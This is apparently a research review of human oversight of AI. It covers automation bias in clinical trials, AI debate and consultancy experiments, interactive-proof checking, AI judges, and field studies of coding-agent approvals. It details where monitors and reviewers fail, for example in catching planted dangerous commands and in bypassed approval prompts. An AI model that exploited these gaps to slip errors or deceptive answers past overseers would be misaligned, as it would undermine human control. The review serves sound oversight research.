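The cornea experiment comes closest to comparing specialists with qualified doctors from outside the specialty. Maehara, Ueno and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of clinical experience in AI-assisted corneal diagnosis*, showed 23 ophthalmologists 60 photographs of inflamed corneas and asked whether the cause was an infection or an immune reaction. The doctors then judged the same photographs with an AI diagnosis attached to each. The researchers had altered the AI diagnoses to be wrong in 30% of cases, choosing cases where the two causes were hard to tell apart.

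On those hard cases, the specialists were barely better than the other board-certified doctors when both worked alone, but they did clearly better when both were given wrong advice. The non-specialists' 30% was well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. When the advice was correct, the specialists gave the right answer about 96% of the time, so greater suspicion of AI does not explain their advantage. They seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad.

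The study was not a randomised trial, and everyone saw the photographs without AI first. The specialists' seven-point drop was not statistically significant, but with only seven specialists, this is weak evidence that the AI did not mislead them. They still got nearly half of the misleading cases wrong.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. They randomised which cases came with a wrong estimate, and half of the estimates the residents saw were wrong. In cases of cancer, early-stage residents chose the right next step 92% of the time with a correct estimate and 48% with a wrong one. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did about as well with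 either.

Their 89% is the best result in the table for any group given wrong advice. However, the residents read written descriptions of the findings, which is easier than spotting them on an image, as real radiology requires. The experiment also compares stages of training rather than specialties, so a hospital choosing between a radiologist and an emergency doctor would have to guess how well the result applies.

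General training about AI did not fully protect doctors from AI errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group's reasoning scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for doctors offered error-free advice. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

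Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done worse. But 20 hours of training is probably more than most deployers will offer under the AI Act's literacy duty, and these doctors still followed bad advice.

Doctors can also fail to learn from results that contradict the AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 105 physicians treat a series of 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately, but they still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and rated it more effective in the first group.

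The physicians' own treatment choices helped hide the error. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover and only 48% of the rest, because more of the first group got the drug. To notice the error, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public. The disease and the drug were invented, so medical knowledge could not have helped much, but a clinician looking for faults in a real tool would need to make the same kind of comparison.

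Reviewers can make the same mistake as an AI without automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. Physicians who did not see it made the same mistake in 19 of 47. The difference could be due to chance, but without the second group, researchers would have attributed all 29 mistakes to the AI.

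### What expert resistance costs

Experts who resist wrong advice may also resist good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors of ear medicine rejected the AI's recommendation in 34% of the cases where it differed from their first diagnosis, compared with 16% for senior residents. The professors were right in 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it and the residents in 14 of 30, so the professors were no more likely to be right when they rejected the advice. The comparison is rough because the professors' first diagnoses differed from the AI's less often, and perhaps in harder cases.

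*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a similar drawback in examinations of the gullet, where experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI's suggestion was correct. Outside medicine, cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and members of the public in 9.0%, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

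These harms grow as AI improves. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases, using GPT-4's own diagnoses, including the wrong ones. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, whether or not they had its help. In that situation, a reviewer who objects at random does more harm than one who approves everything. The radiologists followed wrong diagnoses between 25% and 80% of the time, depending on how the model presented its answer and whether its explanation was correct. The researchers compared general and specialised radiologists only on overall accuracy, so the experiment cannot show which group catches more errors.

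### Experts who redid the work

Knowing a job well does not teach a person how to supervise a machine that does it. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops with 12 people who had graded student work in computer science or psychology. Each participant was given a sample solution and 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, which allowed less than 15 seconds per answer.

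In all four groups, most participants began by grading the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found they could not finish and the AI wasn't saving them any effort. One psychologist knew the task was oversight but "reverted to old habits" because the answers looked like ordinary exam papers. Another thought the switch to oversight would have been easier with more information about the AI.

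Regrading is a reasonable way to check an answer because it gives the reviewer an independent opinion, which is some protection against automation bias. But it takes as long as doing the work without AI, and reviewers under time pressure leave the last answers unchecked.

After reflecting, participants suggested checking more selectively. They would look at answers with zero or full marks, unusual answers that the AI might grade badly, and cases where a point or two decided whether a student failed. Choosing these cases requires an idea of where the AI is likely to go wrong and which mistakes matter most. None of the participants had relied on AI for grading before, so they'd had little chance to learn this.

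The workshops collected experiences and did not measure catch rates, so they cannot show that selective checking finds more errors than regrading. They do suggest that a deployer should not assume a good grader will be good at overseeing AI grading. In the coding experiment, by contrast, heavy users of AI agents had plenty of practice in delegating, but this did not help them find defects. An overseer needs to know the work and also how to divide limited attention among a machine's outputs.

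### Planted errors and real ones

Nearly all of these experiments are small. Nobody can assign people at random to be experts, so specialists may differ from other doctors in age, confidence or attitude to AI as well as in knowledge. Experts did better fairly consistently across programming and several branches of medicine, so expertise probably helps, but how much it helps is much less certain.

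Most of the errors were also planted, and they were far more common than a buyer would accept in a real tool. Half of the risk estimates in the breast-imaging experiment were wrong, as were 30% of the corneal diagnoses. By contrast, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. At that error rate, reviewers with the EduPanel experts' catch and false-alarm rates would reject nearly ten correct outputs for every error they caught. They might well start objecting less often, which would lower their catch rate.

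Another difference is that a real AI often fails on cases that are hard for people too, whereas researchers can plant an error in a case the reviewer would have got right alone. The pathologists' diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer in 93 of those 120 readings, but in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without AI. They switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one only 12 times, and from a wrong one to a right one 477 times. Experiments with planted errors may therefore exaggerate both how often AI leads experts astray and how well experts guard against its errors.

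The medical experiments with chatbots used GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but these experiments cannot show whether the remaining mistakes are easier or harder to spot. If developers remove the obvious ones first, reviewers will be left with errors like the merged timetable, which one programmer in 12 resolved, rather than errors like the missing refund.

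## Experiments on helping non-experts judge AI

Experts working unaided missed about half the errors in most of the experiments above, and many deployers have no expert at all. Researchers have therefore tested whether a procedure can help people without expertise. In two experiments, non-experts became more accurate after reading a debate between AI systems, but their accuracy stayed below 75% in both. A deployer would get 75% accuracy by accepting every answer from a system that is right 75% of the time.

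### How debate and consultancy work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a form of scalable oversight, in 2018. Two copies of an AI system receive the same question and opposite answers to defend. Each writes an opening argument, then replies to the other's. After a fixed number of rounds, a judge picks an answer. The method relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. If so, the debater with the true answer should usually win, even when the judge could not have found that answer alone.

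*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) includes an example debate about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One debater argued, correctly, that the government had banned the flights and so held back an existing market. The other argued that the government had paid for exploratory research and then dropped the idea as unworkable. The first debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who knows nothing about aviation policy now only has to decide whether Concorde really flew, but a judge who doesn't know that either is left choosing between two confident speakers.

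In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Researchers usually make it defend the wrong answer half the time. Nobody argues the other side, so the judge has to find the flaws alone. This is close to how people use a chatbot, except that a chatbot normally defends the answer it rates most likely.

### Early results

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that people were less likely to answer factual questions correctly when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that works only as long as people know things the model does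 not.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped both people and weaker AI models judge answers about a text. The debaters could read the text but the judges could not, so a debater could help by quoting the right passage. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when judges can see the text too, which suggests that debate helped partly by finding relevant passages. A deployer's reviewer can usually see the source material already, such as a scan or a CV, so this benefit would often be smaller in practice.

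### Debate before 507 non-experts

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. They recruited people online and collected 507 decisions on subjects such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and planets outside the solar system. Each person chose between a true claim and a false one, rated their confidence, read or took part in one AI session, and chose again. The researchers told participants not to look anything up. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote all the arguments, and each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

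Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built supersonic aircraft. The researchers wanted roughly equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken general beliefs. If one group was too large, they removed some of its responses at random. People with a mistaken general belief tend to pick the false specific claim too, so an unbalanced sample could score very well or very badly before reading anything from the AI. Including both groups also let the researchers count how many people a debate corrected and how many it misled.

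| What people did | Judgements | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI consultant | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Read a debate, then majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
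| Read a debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Of the 92 people who only read a debate, 19 switched from the wrong claim to the right one and four switched the other way. Another 35 were wrong both before and after. The 16-point gain was statistically significant, but this group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve. The two discussion groups also read debates and answered again before they talked. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% after reading. This smaller gain is probably a better estimate of how much reading a debate helps.

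Consultancy did not improve accuracy, although average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate and consultancy groups' final scores differed by only nine points, which could easily be chance with so few people. The evidence for debate in this experiment therefore comes mainly from how much people changed.

An accuracy of 57.6% is too low for most deployers to rely on, since guessing would give 50%. People with a mistaken general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so they were still wrong more often than right. A deployer could act only on confident judgements, but when Carro and colleagues kept those with a confidence of at least 85, accuracy rose only to 75% and about 72% of the judgements were left out.

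The 57.6% figure is pessimistic in some ways, because real reviewers can look things up and would not usually include a fixed share of people who believe something false about the subject. It is optimistic in others, because every question had exactly two possible answers, one of them true, whereas an AI system in use can be wrong in ways that nobody has listed. The researchers also wrote the claims themselves and did not have experts verify them.

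### Why voting helped

The researchers simulated the group votes after the experiment. They sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and calculated what each group would have decided. In the weighted version, more confident members counted for more.

Voting can turn a small individual advantage over chance into a larger one. If each of three people is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. At 60% individual accuracy, the majority is right 65% of the time, but at 45%, it is right only 43% of the time. Debate can therefore make voting useful by raising individual accuracy from below 50% to above it, and voting then raises accuracy further.

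Weighting opinions by confidence made little difference, giving 47 right decisions out of 72 after debate instead of 45. Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% after the debate to 62.2% after the discussion among people who talked to one another, while their confidence rose. A deployer that wanted to copy the best result would do better to collect three separate opinions than to hold a meeting, but independence is hard to achieve in a small firm, where three colleagues may share the same misconception.

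### When the adviser is usually right

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) also found that debate helped. Its 68 participants, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of them, judged factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. Debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for people with mainstream views, who switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 9% of their debate sessions and 23% of their consultancy sessions. For sceptics, the advantage was about five points and could have been due to chance.

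Recchia and colleagues found no such overall advantage. Their adviser gave its own answer, which was right on 75% of the questions. They told participants that it was usually but not always right. In one study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. All could question a chatbot, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate.

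Working alone, participants were right 55% of the time. After using the chatbot, those who had seen both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group was more accurate than the chatbot itself, which was right 75% of the time. Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

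In the other study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning first. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer. Freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

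Doing research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and verifying each one may make a person more confident in the conclusion. Ten other people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, scored 73% on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, but two others did very badly.

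The studies disagree largely because they compare their methods with different advisers. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that people were right in 84% of sessions where the consultant defended the true answer and 37% of those where it defended the false one. These rates give a rough estimate of how often people would have been right with a consultant that defended the true answer more often.

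| How often the adviser is right | Accuracy of people who consult it | Accuracy from accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 50% |
| 75% | 72% | 75% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% |

With debate, people in the same experiment were right 70% of the time. Consultancy and simply accepting every answer from the adviser would therefore both become more accurate than debate once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. This calculation assumes that people trust every adviser equally. They would probably trust a better one more, which would raise their overall accuracy but also lead them to accept more of its mistakes.

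Testing with an adviser that defends falsehoods half the time is sensible for a developer who suspects that a model may be deceiving people. For a hospital that bought a tool with a good record, it is more useful to compare these procedures with simply accepting the tool's output. None of them did better than that when the judges were human and the adviser was usually right.

Some benefits can still be missed when only overall accuracy is measured. In the chatbot study, people who saw both arguments did significantly better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, with no detectable loss on the others. That would be valuable where a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the freelancers' research lists produced no similar benefit.

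### Clearer displays

A cheaper idea is to show people the AI's work in a form that is easier to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tried this in three studies of an AI agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

The agent's original display listed every step with explanations and screenshots. In the first study, people found it long-winded and missed small mistakes that changed the answer. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong figure.

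The researchers then tried several kinds of summary. A flowchart of the agent's process did worst, because people who saw a sensible plan tended to assume the agent had carried it out properly. A list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions did best, so the researchers built a new display around it that linked each item to the relevant screenshot.

In the final study, 12 new participants each judged four finished tasks with the old display and four with the new one. Half the agent's answers were wrong. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old display and 37 of 48 with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The scores differed because participants rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one.

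People who found an error did so faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But people who missed an error were also more confident with it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. This may be because the display put a green tick beside every requirement the agent had assessed as met, including those it had got wrong. With 12 participants, these figures are rough, but they give deployers no reason to expect a better display to help people catch more errors.

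### Many small checks

People might do better with a series of small checks than with one judgement on the whole answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives mathematical conditions under which such a series is reliable, even if the person sometimes makes mistakes. The idea comes from computer science, where an interactive proof lets a weak computer verify a claim by questioning a much more powerful one.

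The reviewer fixes the claim in advance, asks the AI for one checkable detail at a time, and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. If *n* checks in a row succeed, the reviewer accepts it. In the simplest case, where every check is equally reliable, the result depends on three other numbers:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the reviewer carries out correctly.
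- *c* is the lowest chance that the reviewer carries out a check correctly.
- *a* is the lowest chance that an honest AI supplies the detail the reviewer needs.

There are then two error bounds:

Chance of accepting a false claim ≤ [1 − *c*(1 − *q*)]ⁿ

Chance of rejecting a true claim ≤ 1 − (*ac*)ⁿ

A check is certain to expose a false claim only if it can detect the error and the reviewer carries it out properly. The chance of both is at least *c*(1 − *q*), and the formula assumes that the false claim goes unexposed in every other case. A true claim is safe as long as the AI and the reviewer both perform their roles correctly in every round, which becomes less likely with more rounds.

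Suppose each check would expose a false claim half the time, and the AI supplies what the reviewer needs 99% of the time. The table compares a reviewer who carries out 99% of checks correctly with one who carries out 95% correctly.

| Checks | False claims accepted, 99% reviewer | True claims rejected, 99% reviewer | False claims accepted, 95% reviewer | True claims rejected, 95% reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
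| 1 | at most 50.5% | at most 2.0% | at most 52.5% | at most 5.9% |
| 5 | at most 3.3% | at most 9.6% | at most 4.0% | at most 26.4% |
| 10 | at most 0.1% | at most 18.2% | at most 0.2% | at most 45.9% |

The less careful reviewer is almost as well protected against false claims but may reject far more good work. Adding checks increases these rejections, so a deployer cannot make up for careless reviewers by lengthening the review.

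Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking a multiplication of two large tables of numbers. Redoing the whole calculation correctly would expose any error, but they assume a person has a 6.2% chance of slipping while doing it. Five quick randomised checks, each with at least an even chance of exposing a wrong product, reduce the chance of accepting one to at most 3.3%. The small checks do better here because each is much easier to carry out correctly. If the full calculation were somewhat easier than they assumed, redoing it would meet the same targets by itself.

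Most office work lacks such powerful checks. Suppose an AI produces a conference timetable that breaks one of its 100 requirements. A randomly chosen check has a 1% chance of finding the problem. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, it takes more than 300 successful checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad timetable below 5%. By then the formula gives practically no assurance that a good timetable would be accepted.

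The method also requires a limit on *q* that holds however cleverly the AI answers. Random selection from a complete list of requirements can provide that limit, but asking a chatbot to explain itself cannot. Someone has to write the list, which may take the expertise that is missing. Nobody has tested the method on people, and the reliability figures in these examples are assumptions. Zhang and colleagues cite a discouraging 2020 experiment in which each person judged a single step of an argument. The participants found some of the flaws, but their combined verdict was unreliable.

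### People and AI models as judges

If non-experts struggle even with help, an AI model could take over as judge. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
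| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are clearly more than chance. People gained more than any model, but every model except Gemma still finished with a much higher score than people did. Most of these facts were probably in the models' training data, so their scores reflect recall more than the ability to weigh an argument. A deployer could not count on the training data to cover questions about its own patients or customers.

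To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed models to hold a mistaken general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13% to 8% after debate, while the accuracy of people who really held mistaken beliefs rose from 20% to 44%. The models may have been playing the part they were given, so this is weak evidence that models are harder to persuade than people.

Increasing the number of AI judges from three to seven did not improve accuracy either. When all the judges were copies of one model, judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Mixing different models reversed this pattern.

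On the COVID-19 claims, a plain AI judge scored 69.8% after debate, almost the same as people at 70.1%. Rahman and colleagues raised the AI score to 78.5% by giving the judges human-like backgrounds and beliefs. The two experiments differ on whether AI judges do better than people or only as well, and the answer probably depends on what the model already knows.

Elasky and colleagues tested AI judges on the harder comparison, in which the adviser defends the answer it actually chose. On code and logic puzzles, debate improved judgement in three of five pairings of models, where judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer incorrect answers. A single independent critique produced nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. A deployer could therefore ask a second capable model for one critique instead of running a full debate.

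An AI judge can also stop being useful without any outward sign. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers. On graduate-level science questions, 67% of Sonnet's right first answers and 15% of its wrong ones got through unchanged. On a harder exam, 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones did. Haiku still accepted some answers and rejected others, but its approval no longer favoured the right ones.

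### Use by ordinary deployers

None of these experiments took place at an ordinary deployer. The judges were online volunteers, freelancers, technology workers or AI models, and the researchers knew the right answers. The judges did not have to face the consequences of a wrong decision or fit the task around another job.

A fair trial at a deployer would compare the procedure with what staff already do and with accepting every output, using real cases whose correct answers become known later. It would also have to measure staff time. Debate sessions in Rahman and colleagues' experiment averaged about 11 minutes, so one person could complete roughly 40 in a working day. If three people voted on each case, that would fall to about 14 decisions per person. The recruitment firm with 12 employees might have time to do this for a disputed shortlist, but not for every CV.

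## Observation of people overseeing AI agents at work

In most experiments so far, researchers decided what people had to check and knew which outputs were wrong. At work, people choose what to check, and the developers, engineers and scientists whom researchers have studied often check a plan, a test result or a chart instead of everything an AI agent did. They use their skill to judge where to look, so it is hard to teach this habit to someone without that skill.

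### How developers oversee coding agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used software agents at work at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, because confidentiality agreements and competition made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The researchers chose heavy users at well-resourced firms, expecting other people to find oversight harder.

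The developers did much of their oversight before the agent had produced anything. They wrote instructions, restricted what the agent could delete, drafted a plan with it and split the task into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched the agent work. They reviewed the result afterwards, with a thoroughness that depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line that went into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

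Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts in these final reviews. The last two columns of the table are partly an interpretation of what the developers described.

| Shortcut | Knowledge it draws on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the agent's plan instead of its code | What a sound design looks like, and what agents tend to get wrong | The agent departs from the plan |
| Accept code that passes its tests | What the software is supposed to do, including in unusual cases | No test covers the error |
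| Skim the code, a summary or a diagram | Which parts matter and what looks out of place | The error looks normal |
| Trust the agent in unfamiliar territory | Little or none, though one developer compared two agents' answers | Nobody competent has judged the result |

The first three shortcuts save an expert time, but they would not enable a novice to review the agent's work. One developer skimmed the names and inputs of new functions and asked the agent whether any that seemed out of place were needed. Someone who didn't know the program could skim the same functions and not know which ones to ask about.

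The fourth shortcut shows how easily an expert can end up reviewing work outside their expertise. A developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code looked right, but admitted they were "not a judge of Go".

These are the developers' own accounts. The researchers did not inspect the code, so the interviews cannot show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

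### Who checks agents in production

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of agents already in use, mostly from the point of view of the people who build them. The researchers surveyed 306 practitioners, analysed responses from the 86 whose systems were in production or a pilot phase, and interviewed 20 teams. They report that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation.

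That percentage is based on 31 responses and represents about 23 systems. Respondents could select several methods, and 52% also selected an AI model as a judge. The answers show that people help check most of these systems, but not how much of the checking they do. These people could be domain experts, operators or ordinary users, so the figure also doesn't measure how many systems have a qualified reviewer.

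The researchers recruited survey respondents through events and a course connected with the University of California, Berkeley, an industry meetup, and professional networks. Technology, finance and corporate services were the most common fields. Of the 20 organisations in the interviews, 15 were late-stage or mature and five were younger start-ups. A sample like this would probably not include a 12-person recruitment firm that buys an agent.

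Even these relatively capable organisations limited what their agents could do on their own. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Six of the interviewed teams allowed their agents to read data but not change anything. In one system that diagnosed software failures, the agent recommended a repair and an engineer decided whether to carry it out.

Feedback on mistakes could be slow even with an expert present. A team automating insurance paperwork learned of some mistakes only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. A reviewer in that position might approve the same kind of error for months before discovering it.

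### One scientist and a team of agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed record of an expert working with AI agents, in X-ray experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory. One scientist directed a lead agent and four specialist agents as they mapped the structure of films made of tiny particles. The agents ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and charted the results. Such an experiment would normally need three experts, one each for measurement, analysis and choosing the next measurement.

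The team worked for more than 50 hours over three sessions and kept every message. An AI system then used the messages to identify who had introduced, caught and fixed each error.

| Session | Errors that someone caught | Caught by the scientist | Caught by the lead agent | Caught by specialist agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 17 (20%) | 41 (47%) | 29 (33%) |
| 2 | 162 | 14 (9%) | 66 (41%) | 82 (51%) |
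| 3 | 143 | 26 (18%) | 69 (48%) | 48 (34%) |

The scientist caught 57 of the 392 errors, or about 15%. This percentage doesn't measure how reliably the scientist catches errors, because the total leaves out errors that nobody caught, and an agent may have corrected some errors before the scientist could see them. The errors also varied in importance, and between 32% and 41% were mistaken statements that needed no repair.

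The errors that the scientist caught and the agents missed were often visible in the results. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct, but the scientist saw on a chart that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. A specialist agent then found and fixed the fault in the code. The scientist also noticed that the agents had drifted towards measuring the wrong one of two structures and had calculated orientations from data with no valid signal.

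Agents were better placed than the scientist to find faults in code and logs. They also caught 19 of the 21 errors the scientist introduced, such as naming the wrong data folder. The scientist therefore needed to know what a plausible result looked like, but did not need to check everything the agents did. If the person overseeing the agents had been unable to read the charts, the measurements might have stayed on the wrong grid.

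This evidence still comes from one scientist using one instrument. The AI system that assigned credit for each correction could also be wrong. Of two models from another company, one fully agreed with its account of 84% of the corrections and the other with 79%.

### Approvals and interruptions

Company records cover many more people in much less detail. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve each action, though they could switch the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

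Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work the agent does between stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong.

That interpretation is plausible, but users can interrupt an agent without having caught an error. About a third of interruptions supplied missing information or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people stopped the agent because they already had the help they needed. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start, so experience may not have caused the whole change.

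Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published six months later, reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the approval prompts bypassed. These figures make approval look less careful, yet users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. They may find a plan easier to judge than a technical command, or they may change their minds about what they want.

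In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, though they were not working on their own projects. This is stronger evidence of carelessness than a 97% approval rate, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if one in 100 were dangerous.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the agent, and customers can get more work from the agent when they don't have to approve each step. In February, Anthropic presented rising interruptions as a sign that experienced users were still supervising. In August, it used high approval rates to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automated check. Both arguments favour fewer manual approvals. The numbers may well be right, but they come from one company's product, and Anthropic used Claude to classify much of the February data.

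### More output than people can read

The output of AI agents can grow because they work for longer, one person runs several of them, or more colleagues start using them. But review time grows only if the organisation assigns more. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions examined in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each user instruction led on average to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that much takes roughly ten minutes, not including any testing.

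In sessions where the user showed expert knowledge of the task, the agent typically produced 3,200 words per instruction, compared with about 600 for novices. The people best able to review an agent's work therefore have the most to review per instruction.

Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that when an agent fixed one problem, they felt they had to review the code again in case it had changed something else. Reading the code was also slow because they hadn't written it. One developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size spent a lot of time working out how the program was organised.

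The X-ray scientist faced the same problem. Over the three sessions, the agents sent almost 4,000 messages and changed about 27,000 lines of code. Nobody could have read all of that while running the experiment, but charts were a much quicker way to check the work.

Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had an AI judge estimate its confidence in each output. Experts reviewed the low-confidence outputs, and the teams checked a random sample of the rest. This can save a lot of time, but if the judge assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, an expert will see it only if it falls in the sample.

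Skimming the end of a long record is risky because errors can start much earlier. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A person reading only the final answer would miss that evidence.

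Wang and colleagues left out seven records longer than 200,000 characters because they thought no person or model could read them in one pass. Their sample came from public research collections and contained only failures, so it cannot show how often agents fail at work.

### People who cannot read what they approve

Many people who now use coding agents are not programmers. Anthropic inferred users' occupations from their sessions and found that, in sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs achieved what it calls verified success 29% of the time, compared with 34% for people in software jobs. Anthropic concludes that coding agents are making a programming background matter less for programming successfully.

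Verified success means that an AI classifier judged the user had achieved their goal and found firm evidence in the session, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. None of these rules out a silent defect, such as the ignored refunds in the earlier coding experiment. The similar success rates therefore show that non-programmers can get a program that appears to work almost as often as programmers can, but not that they notice faults as often. Anthropic did not observe what happened to the code afterwards.

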